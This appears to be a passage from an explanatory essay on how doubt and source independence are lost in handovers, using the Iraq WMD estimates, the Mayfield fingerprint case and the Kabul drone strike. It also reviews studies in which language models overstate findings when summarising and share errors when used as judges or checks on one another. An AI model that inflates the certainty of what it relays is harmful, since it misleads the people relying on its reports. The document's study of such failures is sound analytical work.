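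The public then received a shorter, unclassified version, the White Paper. A senior intelligence officer had asked its drafter to avoid "we", since nobody yet knew which body would publish the paper and readers would not know who "we" was. This removed "we judge" and "we assess". He told the staff that he had made the change purely for style, and that he thought the heading "key judgments" made the status of the contents clear. The White Paper also left out the admission of having little specific information, and changed "at least 100 metric tons" and "possibly as much as 500" to "a few hundred". Good style did not require these changes, since a 1998 white paper on the same subject used "we" only once and still expressed its doubts in phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests".

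American inspectors who searched Iraq after the invasion found no such stockpile. The committee had deliberately examined only whether the evidence supported the estimate, not whether the estimate was accurate, so its criticism would hold even if the weapons had turned up. It also found no evidence that political pressure had caused the exaggeration. If that is right, ordinary editing and deference were enough to cause it.

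### When a language model writes the handover

Language models now often rewrite text for the next reader. In doing so, a model can lose how widely a claim applies or how sure its author was, and a study of this should treat the two losses separately.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) studied the first. The study checked whether 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles, produced by ten models, drew broader conclusions than the originals. One trial had found that two doses of the drug dulaglutide beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The three worst models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3, overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model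 and the instructions. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in those experts had written for a medical digest.

Instructing models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, and DeepSeek's rate of overgeneralising rose from 26 to 67 percent. Claude models were the exception, and overall their output did not differ significantly from the originals.

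Peters and Chin-Yee also counted how often a summary turned a finding into a recommendation, which bears directly on whether such tools push people toward acting. In their breakdown by type for the older models, this happened in at most 5 percent of abstract summaries, and the opposite change was about as rare. On this evidence, the models stretched claims far more often than they added advice.

The second kind of loss, of certainty, is closer to "possible launcher" becoming "launcher". Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had language models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model, not told which version was the original, then judged which sounded more certain. In one example, a radiologist gave chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. The paraphrase attributed the space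 to the disease.

Most of the five main models raised certainty between one and a half and two times as often as they lowered it. On radiology, Llama 3.3 lowered it more often than it raised it. In a pipeline that starts from a suspicion, extra certainty mostly strengthens the case for acting, though it would also strengthen a note of "probably harmless".

Repeated paraphrasing made this worse for the radiology sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 percent of them after one paraphrase and 40 percent after paraphrasing its own output four more times, while the share with lowered certainty hardly changed. In the scientific sentences, most of the change came with the first paraphrase. Larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 raised the certainty of 17 percent of radiology sentences, and GPT-5.4 raised it in 16 percent. On the scientific sentences, an explicit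 instruction to preserve certainty balanced the errors between raising and lowering it, but about 40 percent of the rewrites still got the level of certainty wrong.

These figures probably overstate the danger in a normal handover. The researchers chose half the radiology sentences because they contained hedges. People also often disagree about what counts as more certain, although the judging model matched the consensus of 129 human raters better than the average rater did. When Belem and colleagues gave the models whole radiology reports, certainty changed in only 2 to 5 percent of sentences, measured using a method they have not yet fully validated. Even so, at 3 percent, a 20-sentence report has a little under an even chance of containing at least one changed sentence, and that sentence could contain the diagnosis.

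Studies conflict on how to set a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a low temperature because it reduced overgeneralising. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which passed texts repeatedly through translation and back, also found that controlling temperature and restricting the prompt reduced the build-up of distortion. But Belem and colleagues found that the lowest temperature increased changes in certainty, mostly upward, so a setting that preserves facts may not preserve expressions of doubt.

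People lose information in chains too. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019), participants who summarized research papers from earlier summaries kept fewer key phrases than those in a control condition. Outcomes and conclusions were affected most, while less important details often moved to the front. By Belem and colleagues' measure, human-written science news changed the certainty of 24 percent of findings, compared with 44 to 75 percent for the models' news versions, though they caution that this was not a controlled comparison.

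Some AI tools now write the first note as well as the later ones. Nguyen's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* describes an AI agent at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, that takes patients' histories in a primary care programme and sends physicians a structured summary with preliminary diagnoses and treatment suggestions. The agent has the same role as the triage nurses in the heart failure study, but only 4 percent of the nurses' notes named the disease, whereas an agent that routinely suggests diagnoses gives the physician a label nearly every time.

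A plausible first label can easily be wrong. Nguyen cites a study of more than 42 million American emergency visits for chest pain, of which only 5.1 percent ended in a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. More than half the visits had causes outside the heart. Nguyen wants clinicians to form their own view first and then use the AI to challenge it. Nguyen supports this proposal with argument rather than a trial, and it gives up some of the time the agent was meant to save. An agent that offers several diagnoses might do less harm than a nurse who writes one, if the physician reads past the first.

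### What a handover note has to carry

Any proposal to keep more doubt in the record must account for the purpose of a handover, which is to compress information. An hour of drone footage takes an hour to watch, and a ward team that took every patient's history from scratch would treat fewer patients. Hedges also lose their effect with repetition. An officer who reads "possibly" in every line soon stops noticing it, much as the commanders before the Minab strike could pass over a general warning about old intelligence.

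Ly and colleagues suggest giving physicians the patient's signs and symptoms instead of a specific diagnosis. In UCLA Health's *"Anchoring bias" can delay testing and diagnosis by physicians*, Ly also asked medical staff not to anchor their colleagues when relaying information. Their study did not test this remedy, and it would leave out a nurse's hunch, which is often useful. The alternative is to pass on the hunch with enough information for the next person to judge it.

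For the truck, such a note might read: "Possible launcher, about 30 percent. One automatic flag, drone footage of 14 May, no other source. Irrigation pipe more likely." The note gives a percentage because readers can take "possible" to mean quite different things. It lists the evidence so that a later analyst can see that the flag and the label are the same piece of evidence. The date is that of the newest evidence, not the latest review, for the reason the Minab case showed.

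A tired writer will most want to leave out the alternatives. Each one needs a reason attached, as in "pipe, ruled out by close-up". If the note says only "launcher", the next reader can't tell whether anyone considered a pipe. In the emergency department, "short of breath, known heart failure, lung clot not yet excluded" would keep the nurse's information and show the physician that a test for a clot is still missing.

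The confidence, grounds, date and alternatives have to sit in the same line as the label. The estimate on Iraq explained the 500 tons in a footnote, but the summary did not mention the footnote. Where a language model prepares the next version, the software can copy these four items unchanged and let the model rewrite only the rest. As a further safeguard, Belem and colleagues propose a second program that compares each rewrite with its source and rejects those that alter the certainty.

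People may still fill in the fields carelessly, writing "30 percent" with as little thought as they would "possible". But the extra time is modest. On a day with 1,000 targets, an extra minute on each note adds about 17 hours of work, shared among everyone who writes them.

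## How repeated evidence comes to count as independent evidence

If a handover note does not list its evidence, the next reader can only count entries, as the operator in the truck case did. Analysts have made the same mistake with informants' reports, and fingerprint examiners have made it with their colleagues' opinions. An operator can also make it by asking a second AI model to check the first.

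### What a second report is worth

The size of the mistake is easiest to see in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 5 percent means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. When new evidence arrives, the posterior odds (after the evidence) equal the prior odds (before it) times the likelihood ratio. In symbols:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

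H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, P is probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, which was 4 for the detector's flag in the truck case.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a warehouse holds weapons. Then an informant reports weapons there. Informants like this one report weapons in 60 percent of the warehouses that have them and in 10 percent of those that don't, so the likelihood ratio is 6. The odds rise from 1:19 to 6:19, which is a probability of 24 percent, so the warehouse still probably holds no weapons.

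The report now arrives twice more, once from an allied intelligence service and once in another agency's summary. Both copies come from the same informant. An analyst who multiplies the odds by 6 each time the report arrives ends up with odds of 216 to 19, or 92 percent, when the correct probability is still 24 percent.

Bayes' rule handles a second report correctly if the analyst compares how probable that report is when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, given that the first report already exists. A copy of the first report is equally likely to appear whether or not there are weapons in the warehouse, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

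Often nobody knows whether a report is a copy. Suppose there is an even chance that the second report repeats the first, and that it otherwise comes from a different, equally good informant. The second report would then mention weapons 80 percent of the time if they are there (half of 100 plus half of 60) and 55 percent of the time if they aren't. The ratio of these is about 1.5, which raises the probability of weapons from 24 percent to 31. A report known to be independent would raise it to 65. So suspicion of copying should remove most of a report's weight, and an analyst learns little from a report that can't be traced.

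### Three reports from one forgery, a hundred from one man

The intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 invasion includes a clear example of circular reporting. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports on an alleged sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. In 2003, the CIA concluded that this reporting was based on forged documents and recalled all three reports.

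A better-known and more complicated case is that of "Curveball", the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. The foreign intelligence service that questioned him would not let the Americans question him and passed on its own accounts instead. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him.

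The October 2002 estimate, which also gave the figure of 500 tons of chemical agent, attributed the mobile plants to multiple sources. This was literally true, but Curveball had supplied nearly all the detail, and the three other sources were weak. Each had described such plants in a single report. The agency had declared one of them a fabricator that May but had not recalled his report, and analysts were using it again by July. Another retracted his account a year after the estimate.

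The number of his reports should have counted for very little. A hundred consistent and technically sound reports show that a man knows engineering and remembers what he has said, but a competent engineer could also provide them about a plant he had made up. However many reports there are, together they can be worth no more than the evidence that he is honest.

Hardly anyone had gathered that evidence. The branch of the Defense Intelligence Agency that distributed the reports thought its job was only to pass them on, and left the analysts to judge the source. The analysts checked whether the plants were technically plausible. The estimate then described Curveball as "credible", which most readers would take to mean that somebody had vetted him. When a CIA division chief heard from the foreign intelligence service that Curveball might be a fabricator, he did not at first think it important,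 because he assumed there were other sources and, as he later said, could not imagine that Curveball was "it".

After the invasion, American forces found two trailers that the CIA believed were probably mobile weapons plants. Curveball identified parts in photographs of them that resembled those he had described. The trailers were supposed to confirm his story, but the evidence for what they were now came partly from him. The trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen. The CIA recalled his reporting in May 2004.

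According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, the official commission on the prewar intelligence called the reliance on Curveball the "primary reason" that the agencies misjudged Iraq's biological weapons. It also found that he had influenced assessments in areas where he claimed no inside knowledge. This makes his influence harder to trace, because a reader who took one of those assessments as evidence that the mobile plants existed would be counting Curveball's account again without seeing his name.

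### When copying is sensible

In these cases, people lost track of where their information came from. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how a group can also go wrong even when everyone knows exactly what they are copying.

In their basic model, people decide one after another whether to adopt or reject something. At the start, both options are equally likely to be right. Each person has a private signal that is correct with a fixed probability, say 70 percent, and sees all earlier choices but not the signals behind them.

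The first person follows their own signal. Suppose the first two people both adopt, and the third person's signal favours rejecting. The third can infer that two signals probably favour adopting and one favours rejecting, which leaves a 70 percent chance that adopting is right, so it is sensible to adopt. But the third person would have adopted with either signal, so the fourth learns nothing new from that choice. The fourth is in the same position as the third and also adopts, as does everyone after that. In the model, a cascade never stops by itself, even if it is wrong.

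How often a cascade is wrong depends on what people do when the evidence is evenly balanced. If they follow their own signal, a cascade begins as soon as the choices on one side lead by two, and 15.5 percent of cascades settle on the wrong answer. Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that people toss a coin instead, which raises the figure to about 25 percent. A lone person would be wrong 30 percent of the time, so copying helps. But if eleven people with the same signals decided separately and took a vote, the majority would be wrong only 8 percent of the time, because the vote would use all eleven signals, while a cascade leaves most of them unused.

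With the first of those rules, the cascade starts after three or four people on average. If ten people in a row have adopted, only the first two choices carried any information, and the probability that they are right is 84 percent. People in the model know this, but an information cascade becomes a confirmation cascade when a commander mistakes ten matching assessments for ten separate observations and puts the probability above 99.9 percent.

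In one example from the 1992 paper, a referee who learns that other journals have rejected a manuscript becomes more likely to reject it too. Acceptances can't cascade, because the first one ends the series. The reverse would happen in targeting. A reviewer who removes a target from the list ends its review, so later reviewers see only targets that every earlier reviewer has approved. If reviewers learn from one another's decisions as the paper's model assumes, they can start a cascade only toward approving a strike.

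Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated and extended an earlier laboratory test of whether people behave as the model predicts. In one version, they rewarded people for conforming, to imitate proceedings that give people an incentive to make their reports match everyone else's. They observed substantial cascades.

The model also predicts that cascades are fragile. They rest on so little evidence that a small amount of new public information, or a suspicion that circumstances have changed, can reverse them. The Iraq cases don't fit this prediction well. Doubts about Curveball came up repeatedly from 2000 onward, but his claims stayed in use. Sensible copying may explain how people come to agree on a poor hypothesis, but not why they hold on to it so firmly.

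### Reviewers who share their material

Reviewers can make the same mistake without copying one another if they all rely on the same misleading evidence. In the earlier example, each of three reviewers wrongly passes 20 percent of false targets, so if they judge independently, all three pass only 0.8 percent. Suppose instead that in half of cases they all rely on the same flawed material, such as one old photograph, and are either all correct or all wrong. They then pass 20 percent of false targets in those cases and about 10 percent overall, thirteen times the rate when they judge independently.

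Adding reviewers barely helps, since 10 percent of false targets would get through even with forty. Keeping the original three reviewers but cutting the use of shared material from half the cases to a quarter would lower that to under 6 percent.

The Brandon Mayfield case involved both kinds of dependence, copying and shared material. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked other countries to help identify them. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), from the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, describes what the FBI did next.

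A computer searched millions of prints for the closest matches to one of the Spanish prints and returned 20 candidates. An FBI examiner compared them with the Spanish print by eye and, on 19 March, attributed it to Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner, who knew of this conclusion, verified it, and a unit chief agreed. Agents watched Mayfield around the clock and arrested him on 6 May. On 19 May, an expert appointed by the court also attributed the print to him. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield the next day.

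Four experienced people had agreed, and all four were wrong. Much of what they took for evidence was the same resemblance, counted again.

The computer search was one reason. Daoud's prints were not in the database, but the program was built to find the closest prints there, and in so large a collection a stranger's print can be very close. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only one finger in ten million resembles a given print as well as Mayfield's did. If detectives had come to him for some other reason, the resemblance would have been powerful evidence. But a search of 20 million fingers will on average turn up two such strangers even if the culprit isn't among them. The examiner could see that Mayfield's print was remarkably similar, but the search had put it on the list because of that same similarity.

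After finding as many as ten points that really did agree, the examiners counted the resemblance again in smaller details. According to the inspector general, Mayfield's clear print led them to "find" further features in the blurred print from Madrid. These looked like more points of agreement, but a feature that an examiner reads into one print because it is visible in the other will match no matter who left the print, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

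It is less clear how much harm the verifier's knowledge of the first result did. Some members of an international panel convened by the FBI thought it had "tainted" the verification. The inspector general found no compelling evidence of this, mainly because the court's expert, who had no FBI colleagues to contradict, reached the same conclusion. But the verifier had not had to document the reasoning and refused to be interviewed. The expert's opinion is not a clean test either, because the court had asked for a review of the FBI's identification, so the expert almost certainly knew what it was. Still, the prints were unusually alike, and an examiner who knew nothing of the first result might well have made the same mistake. Blind verification, which the inspector general recommended, stops examiners from copying each other's conclusions, but the same misleading evidence can still fool them.

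The FBI received one opinion from outside the chain. On 13 April the Spanish laboratory reported that Mayfield's prints did not match. Two days later, before finding out why, the FBI laboratory replied that it was "absolutely confident". It sent an examiner to Madrid to explain the identification, and agents arrested Mayfield more than three weeks after the Spanish report.

By then the examiners knew that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. One of them admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the match had been with someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless figure from American advertising. Agents had looked into Mayfield's life only because of the fingerprint match and found nothing tying him to the bombings, but what they learned seems to have made the examiners less likely to question the match.

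### Whether a second AI model is an independent check

An operator who doubts an AI advisor's answer can easily ask another company's model the same question. The second model can answer without seeing the first one's answer, which avoids the verifier's problem. The two may still make the same errors, because developers train their models in similar ways and on much of the same text.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Some wrong answers are tempting to anybody, which could explain some of the agreement above chance, but it less easily explains the differences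 between models. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a second model is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

Newer models also tend to make mistakes on the same questions. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses to a prompt was better. On 400 pairs from one dataset, each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means errors coincide only by chance and 1 means the models always fail together. Across all the frontier judges tested, errors were about as correlated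 between models from different companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40).

A standard formula converts such a correlation into a number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges, ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, and n_eff is the effective number of judges, which measures how much separate information they supply. With n = 3 and ρ = 0.56, the three models are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. Adding more judges can never raise n_eff above 1/ρ, which is 1.8 here. Hossain and colleagues warn that n_eff does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

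Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and the panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, against 71.8 percent for its best member. The panel was right more often when all nine agreed, at 90.9 percent, but unanimous independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. By the same measure, the human annotators on Kohli's three datasets of this kind were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges.

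Some of this shared error may come from faulty reference answers rather than from the models. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree. If the reference answer is wrong or arbitrary, several good models will miss it together. This matters most for the strongest models, because when a model is marked wrong in only 8 percent of cases, a few bad reference answers could account for a large share of them. Hossain and colleagues found that false labels hardly changed the correlation for a group of weaker models, which make many more mistakes of their own.

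Forecasting has a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. However, the human range comes from earlier research, and an unforeseeable event makes all forecasters wrong at once, which raises the correlation even if they work independently.

The table shows how much a second opinion helps an operator whose first model is right 92 percent of the time, if the figures of Hossain and colleagues are taken at face value. It compares three sources for that opinion: an ideal independent model; another frontier model, with an error correlation of 0.56; and a small open-weight model (one that anybody can download), which is right only 66 percent of the time but whose errors have a correlation of just 0.07 with those of the frontier models.

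| Second opinion | Chance the first answer is right if the second agrees | Share of the first model's errors that the second contradicts | How often the two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 92% accurate | 99% | 92% | 15% |
| Another frontier model | 95% | 40% | 6% |
| Small open-weight model | 94% | 55% | 35% |

Agreement from another frontier model raises the operator's confidence from 92 percent to 95, when an independent check would justify 99. In the odds formula, this agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.6, compared with 11.5 for an independent check. Disagreement between the two frontier models is far more informative, because the first is then as likely to be wrong as right, and the operator should stop and look. The weak model catches more errors, but it disagrees with the first in a third of all cases, and most of those are false alarms, so a busy operator would soon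 ignore it.

A majority vote can discard correct answers when models make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3 percent of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but models with the wrong answer sometimes outvoted those with the right one. Models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

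It may be possible to choose models that differ more. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how well a compression program could shrink their answers together, a measure of how much structure the texts share. The pairs with the least in common had about half as many shared errors beyond chance as the pairs with the most. Similarity of meaning alone was almost useless for predicting shared errors. The overall relationship was modest, so the method is better for avoiding near-duplicates than for guaranteeing independence.

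All these experiments gave each model the original question, but in a pipeline the second model often gets the existing record instead. If an operator asks another model about the truck and gives it the file that says "probable launcher, resupply observed", the two models share flawed material as well as a tendency to make the same errors. The second model's agreement is then even weaker evidence than the table indicates.

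Checking against something outside the models avoids much of this. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) describes a panel of seven models that scored solutions. Replacing one model's vote with the result of an actual verification made the panel more accurate, but changed the outcome only when the vote was close. In the main experiment, 370 of the panel's 569 errors occurred when the vote was not close, so changing a single vote could not correct them. A confirmation cascade can be expected to produce this kind of error because it ends in agreement. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses such errors by checking some of the claims a panel has accepted against sources when the models are likely to share a blind spot. For the truck, a person or program would have to go back to the footage and find the sprinklers.

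## How people read new evidence to fit the working hypothesis

Rechecking the footage helps only if people read it fairly. On 29 August 2021, American drones followed a white Toyota Corolla around Kabul for about eight hours. Almost everything the driver did made the US military analysts watching the footage surer that he was preparing to attack the airport. He was an aid worker running errands, and the strike on his car killed him and nine members of his family.

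### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

On 26 August, as US forces were leaving Afghanistan and evacuating people through Kabul airport, a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at one of the airport's gates. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of CENTCOM, described the next three days in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before the drone strike, leaders at the airport and in the strike cell (the team running the drones) received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks, some of it conflicting. One recurring report was that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, would use a white Toyota Corolla. Other intelligence pointed to a compound that ISIS-K planners were using, and up to six drones began watching it.

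A white Corolla stopped there at 8:52 a.m. The men in it collected a bag and drove off, and the drones followed. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, a 43-year-old engineer who worked for an American aid group. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) describes how analysts interpreted Ahmadi's day, based on 66 pages of CENTCOM's own investigation that the New York Times obtained through a lawsuit. The table also draws on McKenzie's briefing, Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) and Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*.

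| What the drones showed | How analysts read it | The ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A stop at a building, where the men collected a bag | A visit to an ISIS-K compound; a similar bag had carried the explosives on 26 August | Ahmadi was fetching his employer's laptop from his boss's home |
| Men loading packages and jugs into the trunk | Explosives, partly because the men handled them carefully | The jugs held water for Ahmadi's house, where the supply was erratic |
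| A winding route with many stops | An attempt to avoid security cameras | He was driving colleagues to and from work |
| A man approaching the car in a walled courtyard | A co-conspirator | Ahmadi's cousin, a former contractor for the US military |
| A large fireball after the missile hit | Explosives in the car | Most likely a propane tank behind it |

The original warning was at least partly right, but it was wrong to attach it to this particular car. The next day someone fired rockets at the airport from about 200 metres from the supposed compound, and Times journalists identified the launch vehicle as a white Toyota.

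Just Security points out that Corollas are the most common vehicles in Afghanistan and often appear in threat reports from Kabul. Suppose one car in ten there is a white Corolla and ten cars stop at or near the compound in a day. The chance that at least one is a harmless white Corolla is then 65 percent. The match was therefore weak evidence, as was the match in the fingerprint search that led to Mayfield.

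The errands that followed should have changed the analysts' estimate very little. Suppose that when the car left the compound, they thought there was a 5 percent chance it was the attackers', and they then watched six ordinary things happen, such as a man getting in with a bag. If a commuter is as likely to do each of these things as a bomber, the probability stays at 5 percent. If the analysts treat each one as twice as likely for a bomber as for a commuter, the probability rises to 77 percent by the sixth. Each of the six misreadings is small, and an analyst could defend any one of them.

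McKenzie stressed that this "was not a rushed strike", because the strike cell had spent eight hours checking what it saw against the available intelligence. Watching for longer helps only if some of what the analysts see can count against the hypothesis. In the invented example, a team that stopped watching after two errands would have ended at 17 percent and been much less wrong. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, later reviewed the strike and thought the time had been short. Roll Call reports that analysts normally spend days or more learning a target's routine, but had only hours to learn Ahmadi's.

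At about 11:20, when the men were unloading bags and jugs at the aid group's office, US forces learned that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. This coincidence did support the hypothesis, but how strongly depends on how many other people in a city of several million were unloading something at that time, and surely a great many were.

Evidence that favoured waiting had less effect. According to one witness in the pages Khan describes, new intelligence late in the day indicated that the attack would not come until the next day. That should have made the people involved more willing to watch for another few hours, but they worried that they would lose the car. Ahmadi backed into the courtyard of his home, about three kilometres from the airport, at 4:51 p.m., and the missile hit at 4:53.

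The strike killed three men and seven children, the youngest aged two, according to a list from the advocacy group CIVIC. The strike cell had reported only two adult men. When Said's team reviewed the video, they found a child visible about two minutes before the launch. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that he told reporters the child was "100% not obvious" and that a viewer would have to be looking for one. According to Just Security, he later told the Times that four adults and two children were visible nine seconds before the launch.

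Missing a faint figure on a screen is a lapse of attention, which differs from misreading something one has noticed, but the two are related because people who think they are looking at a bombers' yard have less reason to search it for children. CIA analysts watching through another drone noticed children moments before the impact, but they were not sitting with the strike cell and their warning did not arrive in time. Better reasoning by the strike cell would not have made the warning arrive sooner.

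Said's team interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved. The public summary, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), cites "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" without specifying how much each contributed. Said thought other similarities between Ahmadi's car and the one in the intelligence made the suspicion reasonable, but they are in the classified report, so outsiders can't judge how strong they were.

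### A convoy in Uruzgan and an airliner over the Gulf

In two earlier disasters, people changed or reversed the contrary evidence itself. Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a drone crew in Nevada began following three vehicles in Uruzgan, a province of southern Afghanistan, some kilometres from where an American special forces team was operating. Image screeners in Florida watched the same video and sent the crew written descriptions of it, and the crew spoke to the team by radio.

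The screeners reported possible children. The drone crew questioned this, the children were then described as "adolescents", and the ground commander came to believe he was facing a convoy of fighting-age men. When the vehicles turned away from his team, people following them interpreted the turn as a flanking manoeuvre. Helicopters then attacked the convoy and killed up to 23 civilians. The Army's inquiry, led by Major General Timothy McHale, put much of the blame on inaccurate reporting by the drone crew.

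The word "children" carried less weight after a handover, as the word "possible" can. The convoy's change of direction is a clearer example of misreading. Attackers do sometimes circle round, but families on a long drive are far more likely to move away from a firefight than fighters on their way to join it, so the turn should have lowered everyone's estimate that the convoy was hostile. If driving either toward the team or away from it counted as a sign of attack, no route could have cleared the convoy.

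On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civilian planes shared. A sailor had picked up an identification code associated with F-14 fighters, probably from a military plane still on the ground there. As the aircraft approached, crew members reported that it was descending and gaining speed, which would fit an attack. The captain fired two missiles, which destroyed Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board.

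The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's statements with the data the ship's combat system had recorded. The recordings showed the airliner climbing steadily from takeoff until the missiles hit it. The inquiry concluded that stress and an unconscious effort to make the data fit an expected attack had probably distorted the reports. It called this effort "scenario fulfillment". Later analysts offered another explanation for part of the error. The network had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a distant military plane that was descending, so anyone who called up the old number would have read out the military plane's altitude instead.

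The captain also had a recent reason to fear waiting. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft approached the frigate USS Stark, which did not defend itself, and the aircraft's missiles killed 37 of the ship's sailors. Crews can evidently settle on a harmless explanation as well as a threatening one.

### Analysts who all grew more confident

Experimenters can do something close to rerunning the day in Kabul with a different first hypothesis to see whether the jugs would still have looked like explosives.

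Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989), in *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, gave Army intelligence analysts a realistic battlefield scenario and asked which route the enemy would most likely take and how confident they were in their answer. The analysts then received three updates that mixed reports supporting their first answer with reports contradicting it, and they made a new judgment after each update. At the end, they rated how much each item supported or undermined their hypothesis.

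The analysts all saw the same reports but had not all picked the same route, yet their confidence was generally high and tended to rise whichever route they had chosen. If only two routes are possible, the same evidence cannot make both more likely, though with three it could rule out one and make the other two more likely. Confidence may have risen because analysts, when rating individual items, gave contradictory reports less weight than supporting ones, even though they usually recognised the contradiction. They often regarded a contradictory report as neutral, and sometimes as a deliberate deception by the enemy.

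The last of these is hard to judge because armies do deceive each other. Suppose an analyst is 70 percent sure that the attack will come in the south, and then tanks appear in the north. An enemy planning a northern attack would put tanks there 80 percent of the time, and one planning a southern attack would do so 40 percent of the time, as a feint. The possibility of a feint makes the tanks weaker evidence, but they are still twice as likely under a northern plan, so the analyst's confidence in the south should fall from 70 percent to 54. An analyst who dismisses the tanks as a feint stays at 70, and can keep doing so however many tanks appear. In Kabul, an analyst could likewise explain a route that made little sense for a bomber as an attempt to avoid cameras.

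The study's main strength is that trained people made these errors on a task much like their own work. But it was an exercise, and no lives depended on the answer. Tolcott and colleagues also found that analysts sought confirming evidence. In a later experiment, members of the same group found that analysts who chose which items to look at paid more attention to contrary evidence than those who received everything. If that holds up, a steady feed of updates may be a bad way for analysts to learn that they are wrong.

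### Doctors and the neutral finding

Medical researchers have directly measured the error that turned a neutral loading into "resupply" in the truck case. They call it information distortion.

Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012), in *Information Distortion in Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments*, gave 102 physicians three written cases, each with two competing diagnoses. A breathless patient, for example, might have heart failure or chronic lung disease. The opening information, which the researchers call the "steer", favoured one diagnosis. The physicians then rated how far each further finding supported one diagnosis over the other.

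In *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016) reused two of the cases and explained how distortion is measured. The steer consists of three findings that strongly support one diagnosis. Each neutral finding that follows supports both diagnoses equally, and the physician rates it on a 21-point scale running from one diagnosis to the other. A control group of 36 physicians had rated the same findings under conditions that kept them from forming a preferred diagnosis. Distortion is the amount by which physicians with a leading diagnosis rate a finding as more favourable to it than the control group did.

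Unlike the earlier cases, this method can detect bias without anyone knowing what the patient really has. In the 2016 study, half the physicians were steered at random toward one diagnosis and half toward the other. If each group tended to read the same finding as support for the diagnosis it was given first, that diagnosis influenced how the physicians read the finding.

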